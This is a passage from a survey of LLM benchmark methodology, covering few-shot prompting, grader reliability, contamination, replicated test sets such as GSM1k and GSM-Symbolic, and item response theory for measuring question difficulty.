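Few-shot prompts remain common for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Yandex used five examples for most tests of knowledge in its November 2026 report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. Some developers also use few-shot prompts for finished models. *MobileMoE* (2026), which covers small models for phones, gives base and finished versions the same number of examples: five for MMLU, eight for GSM8K and 25 for ARC-Challenge. *ShopX* (2026) uses the same eight examples, the first on a list, for every GSM8K problem, but uses none for GPQA-Diamond.

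For its reasoning tests, Yandex picked examples that produced strong results across several models. This is a sensible way to avoid prompts that break a model, but it means the examples are not a random sample. If a tester tries ten sets of examples whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and reports the best score, it will on average be about 3 points higher than a typical set's score.

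Pushkin and colleagues argue that few-shot prompts have become an unfair default for models that already reason step by step. Mathstral, a mathematics model from 2024, scored 83.8% on GSM8K without examples and at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset. Examples that Mathstral had generated lowered its score far less, and they suggest that imitating somebody else's style distracts the model. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.3% with the problem alone, up to 80.3% with the dataset's examples, and 81.4% with only "Let's think step by step" added to the problem. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise found that for strong models, examples mainly show the format of the answer.

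*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, left out few-shot examples to remove one source of variance. Scores can still vary with the wording of the instructions, and using no examples can itself favour some models. Yandex tested its own model and competing models from Qwen and Nvidia on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. With one worked example, all three scored between 50.4% and 50.5%. Without the example, and with more randomness in the models' choice of words, Yandex's model scored 60.4%, Qwen's 51.9% and Nvidia's 34.7%.

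### Reliability and the number of graders

If a prompt or grader raised every model's score equally, comparisons between models would be unaffected. The LiveCodeBench results show an interaction instead, in which a change of conditions helps some models more than others. Only interactions of this kind matter for a ranking. For a test with *n*_q questions, *n*_g graders and *n*_r repeated gradings, the error variance of a system's score relative to the other systems is

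$$\sigma_\delta^2=\frac{\sigma_{sq}^2}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma_{sg}^2}{n_g}+\frac{\sigma_{sqg}^2}{n_q n_g}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_q n_g n_r}.$$

A system here is a model with a particular prompt. The component *σ*²_sg, for example, is large when graders disagree about which systems are better. Generalizability theory compares this error with *σ*²_s, the variance of the systems' true averages:

$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

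This generalizability coefficient runs from 0, when the differences in score are all error, to 1, when they are all real. Researchers often aim for at least 0.8. If the score itself matters and not only the ranking, they use the dependability coefficient Φ. It has the same form but also counts as error anything that raises or lowers every system's score together, such as a strict grader or a hard set of questions.

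Repeated runs can make ratings look more reliable than they are. In Kishore's simulated data, created to illustrate the method, five runs with the same prompt and grader agreed almost perfectly, at 0.93. The generalizability coefficient for a single rating was 0.74 when other prompts and graders counted as equally acceptable. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two prompts and two graders raised it to 0.88.

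Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies the theory to benchmarks where a language model grades open-ended replies. With a single grader and unlimited questions, every error term disappears except one, so reliability levels off at

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sg}^2}.$$

To find this ceiling, Anand had nine language models grade replies from 42 systems three times each, on a scale of 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, the ceiling was 0.600, so a single grader could never reach 0.8. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 graders.

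The small number of questions explains much of that second figure. Anand's variance components imply that 30 questions would limit reliability to about 0.82 even with unlimited graders. By the same formula, about five graders would be enough for all 80 MT-Bench questions.

The results also depend on which graders are considered acceptable. The nine graders included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate, and Anand treats the other six as the main panel. With those six, the ceiling on MT-Bench rises to 0.798 and the number of graders needed with 30 questions falls to five. MT-Bench's own grading instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply some reference answers, also gave a ceiling of 0.798, and three graders were enough.

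Asking graders which of two replies was better worked best. In a smaller experiment with 24 questions, the ceiling was 0.986 and one grader was enough. But graders favoured the first reply, so a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when it came second. Testers can balance this out by running every comparison in both orders.

Anand also collected 17 improvements that published papers had reported on MT-Bench. The median improvement was 0.17 points after conversion to the 0-to-5 scale. If one grader from the panel of nine scored the answers to all 80 questions, two systems would have to differ by 0.54 points for the difference to be distinguishable from error, and none of the 17 improvements was that large.

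The 42 systems were 14 models, each tested with three prompt set-ups. On MT-Bench, differences between set-ups of the same model made up 55.7% of the variance between systems. If the aim is to compare models, this variance counts as error, which lowers the single-grader ceiling for the panel of nine from 0.600 to 0.404.

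## Scores on newly written questions

If a benchmark's questions behave like random draws from a population, a second set written the same way should produce nearly the same scores. Several teams have tested this. A score can change because the new questions happened to be easier or harder, the model was trained on the old ones, the new writing method makes questions systematically harder, or the model relied on the original wording.

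### New photographs for ImageNet

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from image recognition. Researchers had used ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects they show, to compare programs for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected photos from the original source, Flickr, that were uploaded in a similar period, and gave online workers much the same labelling task as before. Programs scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images than on the old ones. The best program's score fell from 83% to 72%.

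To find the cause, they split the drop into three parts. If *A* is a program's accuracy, *S* the old test set, *D* the population behind it, and *S*′ and *D*′ their new counterparts, then

$$A_S-A_{S'}=\underbrace{(A_S-A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(A_D-A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(A_{D'}-A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}} .$$

Sampling error was too small to matter, because a 95% interval for 10,000 images extends at most one point either way. The adaptivity gap arises when researchers tune programs on the test. Later programs had gone through more rounds of tuning, so this gap should have made them lose more, but they lost slightly less. AlexNet, one of the oldest, dropped 12.5 points, and the best program dropped 10.7. Recht and colleagues concede that this does not rule out tuning that inflates every program's score equally.

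That left the distribution gap. In the labelling task, workers picked out the photos that showed a named object, and the share of workers who picked a photo is its selection frequency. The researchers drew three test sets from the same pool of photos:

| How they chose the photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies in the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
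| Any photo with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The photos with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Recht and colleagues had checked the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. They concluded that small details of the selection process had made the new images harder, and that the programs did poorly on slightly harder images.

The drop on the matched set is puzzling because the original photos had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same task, so by that measure the new photos were no harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop to noise in the measure. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with two-headed ones by flipping each coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads every time and seem to match, but they won't keep doing so in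 later flips. Recht and colleagues had asked only about ten workers to judge each photo. ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the confusing photos, while the Flickr pool still had many, so a high frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr photo than for an ImageNet one.

Engstrom and colleagues work through a simplified case. If true frequencies in the pool follow a Beta(*α*, *β*) distribution, those in the original set follow Beta(*α* + 1, *β*), and *n* workers judge each photo, then a share

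$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

of the matched set has the intended distribution and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With *α* = *β* = 2 and ten workers, that share is only 71%. When the team had 40 workers judge each photo, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they could not account for 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop, with a margin of 1.5 points. Most of the apparent failure to generalize was therefore a real difference in difficulty that the matching had hidden.

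### When the test is in the training data

Contamination breaks the independence between model and test that the holdout method requires, and it does so even if a lottery chose the questions. Suppose a model would answer a share *a* of the population correctly, and has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen share *c* of the benchmark. Its expected score is

$$a+c(1-a).$$

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised a fifth of a benchmark's answers will score 68%. In Meng's identity, this inflation is again a correlation between a question's score and its inclusion in the benchmark. Contamination creates the correlation because inclusion raises the score, whereas a difficulty filter creates it by using the score to decide which questions to include.

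*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents direct evidence of contamination, reporting that base models reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. It also describes a music task in which Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when asked to list its instructions, gave four vocal ranges that appear only in the task's hidden test. That case is less conclusive because vocal ranges are partly conventional, so the model might have learned them elsewhere.

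Developers can also contaminate a benchmark without leaking anything. Bean and colleagues point out that when many people work to improve a benchmark score, they keep the methods that suit that benchmark.

### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues at the company Scale AI repeated the ImageNet experiment for school mathematics in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write a counterpart to GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 questions, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K questions and wrote new ones that needed a specified number of steps. Other people then solved the new questions without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 questions, 1,375 passed the checks. The team dropped another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K,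 leaving the 1,205 questions of GSM1k.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether GSM1k and GSM8K were equally difficult. People asked to pick out one GSM1k question mixed with four from GSM8K were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 questions from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K's publication, did about equally well on both. No single check is decisive, because the timed test involved few people and the two old models are too weak to reveal a difference that affects only better ones. Together, the checks make it unlikely that GSM1k is much harder.

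The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that gets about 75% right, the difference between two sets of this size has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance can explain a drop of 3 points but not one of 8. The Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost few or none. A general difference in difficulty would have affected all of them. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more points, although this explained only about a third of the variation (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Of the experiments with new questions, this one provides the strongest evidence of contamination, though it can't show whether models memorised the test questions or trained on close imitations of them.

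The contaminated models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but solved more than half of the new questions. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the strongest models showed no drop either because their developers had kept the test out of the training data or because the models could solve the questions regardless. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula for contaminated scores supports this explanation. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, memorising a fifth of the answers adds only one point, which is too small to detect in a comparison of this size. A strong model that shows no drop may therefore have seen the test.

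### Templates and altered tasks

Templates make it easy to produce new questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to an average of 82.1%, and Mathstral from 80% to 74%. GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%, and o1-mini gained 1.5 points. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination had inflated the original scores, and hypothesised that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Their results table calls for some caution because it lists the same GSM-Symbolic score and standard deviation for the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models.

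Chance affects this comparison more than the 5,000 variants might suggest, because each model's original score rests on only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's original score of 88% has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a significance test that treats the original score as exact. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), and in a later version of the GSM-Symbolic paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions. The number of models whose scores fell is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to contain convenient numbers, every model would do worse on the variants.

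Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and analysed the answers with a generalised linear mixed model that gives each template its own difficulty. Scores changed significantly for only eight models. With 100 original questions, the test could easily miss a modest drop, so the other 12 results do not rule one out.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. They adjusted for this using the sum of the logarithms of the numbers in each question, which roughly counts the digits a model has to handle. After the adjustment, half the remaining cases were no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the drop was also no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic. Mirzadeh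 and colleagues had argued that the numbers were too small to matter, since two of their models added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But a word problem takes more than one addition, and small error rates accumulate.

The original paper's most dramatic result came from adding an irrelevant remark to each question. In one example, a boy picks kiwis over three days and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63%, and one small model lost over 65 points. Apple did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar remarks for 945 questions and GPT-5.5 to judge whether each remark was truly irrelevant. The original drop reappeared on the full set. On the 117 questions that passed this check, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost at most 2 points, which was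 indistinguishable from zero. Many of the supposedly irrelevant remarks were ambiguous, and a sensible reader might have used them.

However, this audit also filters the questions. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of them and a second model kept 36%, and a language model may judge relevance the same way the tested models do. The drop stayed near zero with either auditor, which makes the ambiguity explanation more convincing, but a human audit would be a better test.

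Models have also scored lower on altered programming tasks. MaxxBench makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points on the modified versions. The difference between scores on two unrelated samples of 89 tasks would have a standard error of about 7 points, and pairing each task with its original probably reduces that, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. However, a changed requirement can also make a task harder, and the scores alone do not distinguish this effect from memorisation.

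### The same questions in other words

Paraphrasing changes a question's wording but not its content. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, and left the answer options unchanged. On average, the 34 models they tested changed their answers with the wording on 15% to 30% of the questions.

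To measure the effect on scores, Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 versions of each benchmark, choosing one wording of each question at random. On MMLU, 28 models' scores on the original wording were above the middle half of their scores on these versions, five were within it and one was below it. These counts exaggerate the effect, because even a trivial drop from the original score would count. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so random choices of wording largely cancel out and the middle half is probably well under one point wide.

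With so many questions, chance can't plausibly explain a consistent decline. Instead, the models may be sensitive to wording in general, they may have memorised the original wording, or the paraphrases may be worse questions. Nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4o mini was also instructed to avoid negations, which could easily spoil a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?"

Lunardi and colleagues compared older benchmarks with newer ones to look for signs of contamination. More models lost points on the older ones, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not significant. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), however, found that models were more sensitive to rewording where contamination was greater. If so, sensitivity to wording is partly a result of contamination, and researchers cannot treat the two as separate causes in a paraphrase experiment.

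### A new competition every year

Mathematics competitions regularly supply new questions, and their organisers try to make sure they are original. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on each competition within hours or days of its publication. This largely removes the risk that a model trained on the questions, but one year's competition may be harder than the last. To allow for this, *MathArena* compared models with human contestants. If a score of 10 in one year puts a contestant at the same percentile as a score of 8 the next, a model's score should fall by a similar amount.

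Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted from their AIME 2025 scores, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B exceeded its predicted score by about 40 points. The gap was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less well known and less likely to appear in training data.

Each AIME has only 30 questions. For a model that scores 80% on both, the difference between two years has a standard error of up to 10 points, so the typical excess could be luck for any one model. Testing more models helps little, because they all answer the same 60 questions. The human comparison is also imperfect, since a question can be hard for people and easy for models. The contrast with HMMT and the outlying result for QwQ are better evidence of contamination, because a hard year would not affect only one model.

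MathArena treats repeated attempts as separate questions when it calculates its published error bars, a mistake Miller warns against. GPT-5 scored 55%, give or take 10.9 points, on 20 programming-based problems from Project Euler. MathArena calculated that margin by treating four attempts at each problem as 80 independent answers. The margin could be up to twice as wide for accuracy on similar problems beyond these 20. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids treating repeated attempts as separate questions in its AIME and HMMT results.

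A new question can also resemble an old one, so a recent publication date does not guarantee that a model has seen nothing like it. The MathArena team found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 questions and one HMMT 2025 question online. Most were easy and did not affect the overall results.

Dates are most useful when researchers compare two versions of the same model. *Seirênes* (2026) reports that its training method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2026 from 5.3% to 17.8%. The original model came out in September 2024, well before the competition, and both versions answered the same questions, so neither pretraining on the answers nor an easier year can explain the gain. The main remaining doubt is whether the gain was due to chance, since it amounts to fewer than four questions out of 30.

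LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming. It continuously collects problems from competition websites and records when each was published, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. According to *SOD* (2026), version 6 contains 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. That release has no safe problems for a model with a later training cutoff. Models with earlier cutoffs are tested on different sets of problems depending on their cutoff dates, which brings back differences in difficulty.

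### Hidden test sets

Instead of replacing questions, evaluators can keep them secret. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. Defense One (2026) reported that researchers contribute unpublished datasets, each with a task, and developers submit their models, with the first evaluations due in August. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST plans to add language tasks later.

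When developers hand over the model, testers don't have to send them the questions, which earlier hidden tests required. To run GSM1k on commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies' servers and trust that nobody would train on them. They kept a few extra questions back in case someone did, and promised to publish the whole set by June 2025.

The MathArena team objects that outsiders cannot verify results on private benchmarks and that the makers may give some companies access but not others. Writing new questions is also expensive, and Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of $500,000. A developer can still tune a model to a hidden test without seeing the questions, by submitting many versions and comparing their scores. Hiding a test does not make its questions representative either. A secret set of genomics images reflects whatever the contributing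 laboratory had, just as a public set would.

A hidden set of questions is most informative when compared with a public set from the same source. In the ideal experiment Recht and colleagues describe, a benchmark's makers collect twice as many questions as they need, split them at random, publish one half and keep the other private for several years. The two halves would differ in difficulty and wording only by chance, and a standard error would show how large that difference could be. Any larger gap in scores would have to come from contamination or tuning. They knew of no such split for the image datasets they studied, so they had to imitate the original selection process.

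### Scores and rankings

Rankings held up better than scores in most of these experiments. On ImageNet, a program's old accuracy predicted its new accuracy almost perfectly through the line

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2 \text{ points}.$$

In the paraphrase experiment, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. Tau is 1 when every pair of models keeps its order and 0 when as many pairs swap order as keep it. MathArena found rank correlations above 0.8 between AIME, HMMT and a third competition.

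Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each program *j* has a skill *s*ⱼ, and the difficulties of the images follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), then average accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

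A harder test has a higher *μ*, which lowers every program's accuracy but cannot change their order. If the fraction in brackets falls by 0.3 for every program, one at 90% drops to 84% and one at 60% drops to 48%. The better program loses less accuracy even though it is no more robust, as happened with ImageNet.

Like NIST's GLMM, this model assumes that the same questions are hard for every program. That assumption fails when only some programs have seen the questions in training, which is why QwQ-Preview-32B stood out on AIME 2024 and why Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k than others with similar GSM8K scores.

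Ranks near the top can also be uncertain even when rank correlations are high. The models in the paraphrase experiment had average accuracies from 24% to 87%, and a change of a few points cannot reorder models that far apart. On MathArena, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 scored within one point of each other, and the confidence intervals for their ranks ran from first to fourth or fifth place.

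## How difficulty is measured and distributed

The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is its failure rate, the share of attempts that get it wrong, which depends on who made the attempts. Jiang and colleagues calculated pass rates on 567 MMLU questions for 66 models from before November 2023, and on 1,000 questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, for 72 models from after June 2024. They warn that the two sets of pass rates are not comparable. Newer models may well pass a harder question more often than older models pass an easier one.

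### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) tackles this problem by giving each model an ability *θ*ₘ and each question a difficulty *b*ᵢ on the same scale. In the one-parameter model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 and which closely resembles NIST's mixed model,

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta_m-b_i),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose three weak models with abilities of −2, −1 and 0 try a question ten times each, and 15 of the 30 attempts succeed. Three strong models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 try a different question ten times each, and again 15 attempts succeed. Both questions have a failure rate of 50%. The best estimate of a question's difficulty is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the observed number. For the first question,

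$$10\,\big[\sigma(-2-b)+\sigma(-1-b)+\sigma(0-b)\big]=15 .$$

The solution is *b* = −1, which gives the three models chances of 27%, 50% and 73%. The same calculation for the second question gives *b* = 2. A model with an ability of 2 would have a 95% chance of answering the first question correctly and a 50% chance on the second.

In practice, analysts have to estimate the abilities too. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes two approaches. One treats every ability and difficulty as an unknown number and finds the values that make the observed results most probable. The other treats the abilities as random draws from a population and estimates their distribution along with the difficulties. Both assume local independence, meaning that once a model's ability is known, its result on one question doesn't help predict its result on another. Questions about the same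 passage can easily violate this assumption.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) sets the average ability of its models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. A difficulty of 2 would mean something else in a study of stronger models, unless the two studies shared some questions or models to link their scales.

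When every model attempts every question equally often, the one-parameter IRT model ranks questions in the same order as their failure rates. The equation above uses only each question's total number of right answers, so two questions with the same total get the same difficulty, regardless of which models failed them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer IRT to failure rates because a question's difficulty should depend on how capable the models that fail it are, but the one-parameter model doesn't account for that in this case either. Its advantages over failure rates are that it estimates how far apart questions are in difficulty and can compare questions that different models attempted.

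Two further parameters make the curve more flexible:

$$P(\text{correct})=c_i+(1-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big).$$

The discrimination *a*ᵢ describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. Without guessing, a model one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly when *a* is 2, but only a 62% chance when *a* is 0.5. The guessing parameter *c*ᵢ is the chance that a very weak model succeeds, typically 25% with four options. At 25%, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance instead of 50%.

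### Dependence on the models tested

If the one-parameter model is right, the log-odds of success on two questions differ by the same amount for every language model, weak or strong, so any group of language models should give roughly the same difference in difficulty. Sun and colleagues tested this for 21 benchmarks by removing each of their 12 language models in turn and estimating the difficulties again. The new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. This is a mild test, because 11 of the 12 language models stayed the same each time. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of language models can be much less precise than those estimated from large samples of people.

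Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined a weaker requirement, that a stronger model should be at least as likely as a weaker one to answer any given question correctly. They ranked six models by accuracy and ran each one 20 times per question. For each question, they then found the best-fitting success rates that never fell as the models got stronger. They flagged the question if the actual results differed from these rates by more than chance would explain at the 5% level.

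Between 48% and 58% of GPQA questions were flagged, depending on which six models were used. Only 4% to 8% of the competition problems in MATH were flagged, close to what false alarms could produce. The choice of models mattered most clearly for the school problems in GSM8K, where 3.8% were flagged with six Qwen2.5 models and 28.1% with a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. Some flagged questions, when inspected, had duplicate options or wrong reference answers. But a question can also be flagged because a weaker model happens to know its subject well, so the flagged questions, including those in GPQA, are worth reviewing but not necessarily faulty.

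### Whether one ability is enough

*JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single ability cannot describe language models. The researchers fitted an item response model with a discrimination parameter to 112 models' answers on ten benchmarks. They found many questions with discrimination near or below zero, meaning that stronger models did no better on them, or did worse. They also point out that stronger models often missed questions that weaker ones solved, but this is poor evidence because luck alone would produce it. If one model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 60% chance, the stronger model will miss a fifth of the questions that the weaker one gets right.

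Jiang and colleagues found a more convincing case in a set of simple deduction puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. Based on the models' results, the questions fell into three groups that matched the answers almost exactly: sheep in one group, wolf in another, and mouse or cat in the third. The models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name as well as in their skill at deduction.

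One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates one for each subject area, but subjects may not be the right division. When Jiang and colleagues analysed MMLU-Pro, the four main dimensions seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as recall and multi-step calculation, more than subjects. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, defend using a single ability, arguing that all language models first learn to predict internet text, which might outweigh whatever else distinguishes them.

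Sun and colleagues tried statistical models with two and three abilities, but most of the calculations did not settle on stable values. These failures do not show that one ability is enough, because twelve language models provide little information for estimating several abilities. Chen and colleagues also note that rotating the abilities leaves the predictions unchanged unless the analyst adds constraints, so repeated calculations can produce different ability values but the same predictions.

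The evidence on discrimination is also mixed. A criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured the one-parameter model on 21 of Sun and colleagues' 25 benchmarks. But *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that adding a discrimination parameter and then a guessing parameter improved the fit in most of its data. With only 12 models, the penalty for giving each question its own discrimination parameter may outweigh the improvement in fit, even if the questions do differ in discrimination.

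Analysts can test local independence separately. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) recommends the *Q*₃ statistic, which measures whether two questions' results still correlate after subtracting what the fitted model predicts. A high value suggests that the questions share something besides the main ability. Analysts can then refit the model to allow for such questions and see how much they affected the estimates.

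### Faulty questions that look hard

A question with a wrong answer key also looks difficult, because good models fail it. To tell the two apart, Land and Bikel add a ceiling *d*ᵢ, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would give the answer in the key:

$$P(\text{correct})=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big).$$

A sound question should have a ceiling near 1 however hard it is, because a sufficiently strong model would solve it. If its answer key is wrong, the ceiling is low. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and flagged the questions for which 0 gave the better fit.

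One study used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks to find questions whose labels looked wrong. Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong label. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong, using the judgements of several strong models, so it may share some of their mistakes. The method also needs many models. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, the share with wrong labels fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Even with many models, the method cannot distinguish a question with a wrong label from one where all the strongest models choose the same tempting wrong answer.

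Hardy and colleagues score each question by how well its results predict results on the rest, without fitting an IRT curve. They assume that the questions measure one ability, so success on any of them should tend to go with success on the others. They send the worst-scoring questions for review. This can catch wrong answer keys, marking errors, ambiguous wording and questions that test something else, but the score doesn't show which of these problems a question has.

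### A ranking reversal

Suppose model A answers 95% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, while model B answers 90% and 50%. Their overall scores depend on the mix:

| Share of hard questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.5% | 86% |
| 20% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 70% |

Model A leads when fewer than a fifth of the questions are hard, and model B leads when more are. Anyone who knows their own mix of easy and hard questions can reweight existing results to match it. On a benchmark with 180 easy and 20 hard questions, counting each hard question nine times gives the scores for an even mix.

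Reweighting makes the scores less precise, because half of each new score depends on only 20 questions. With one attempt per question and no correlation between the models' results, B's lead of 7.5 points would have a standard error of 7.7 points. The tester should also use other models to decide which questions are hard, because sorting them by A's own failures would penalise A, as a difficulty filter does.

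An IRT model with a single ability and positive discrimination cannot produce this reversal, just as a harder test could not reorder the programs in Recht and colleagues' model of ImageNet scores. A true reversal requires the language models to differ in more than one ability.

This creates a tension in the work of Sun and colleagues, who measure difficulty with the one-parameter model and then warn that the wrong mix of difficulties can reverse a ranking. Their theory allows accuracy to vary with difficulty in any way, and their difficulty estimates may still order questions usefully when the one-parameter model is only roughly right. But the more often such reversals occur, the less well a single difficulty scale describes the questions.

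### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark's difficulties so that its easiest question is at 0 and its hardest at 1. If *s*(*z*) is a model's expected accuracy on questions of difficulty *z*, its score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(z_i)=\int s(z)\,d\nu_B(z),$$

where *ν*_B is the distribution that puts a weight of 1/*n* at each question's difficulty. A user may care about a different target distribution *μ*. The researchers compare the two using the Wasserstein distance *W*, the smallest average distance that the questions would have to move along the scale to match the target. For a uniform target, with the difficulties sorted from lowest to highest, it is

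$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_{(i)}-\frac{i-\frac12}{n}\right| .$$

This distance limits how misleading a comparison can be. Let *D*_B be the difference between two models' scores on the benchmark and *D*_μ the difference under the target. If the models' accuracy gap changes by at most *L* per unit of difficulty, then moving a question a certain distance changes its contribution by at most *L* times that distance. Averaging over all the questions gives

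$$|D_B-D_\mu|\le L\,W .$$

If the models differ by more than *LW* under the target, the benchmark must rank them in the same order. In the example above, A goes from leading by 5 points on easy questions to trailing by 20 on hard ones. If this change is steady across the scale, *L* is 0.25. MATH-500 is 0.164 from uniform, so its score difference could be off by up to 4.1 points. Random variation in the answers can add up to 4.3 points, at 95% confidence, when each model attempts the 500 questions eight times. The guarantee therefore helps little in comparing models with similar accuracy, and finding *L* requires measuring how each model's accuracy changes with difficulty.

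Sun and colleagues applied the method to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science, medicine and other fields. For 21 of them, they ran 12 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with 4 to 32 attempts per question. For the other four, which test models acting as agents, they used published results. Ten benchmarks were at least 0.10 from uniform:

| Benchmark | Questions | Distance from uniform | Largest gap |
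|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
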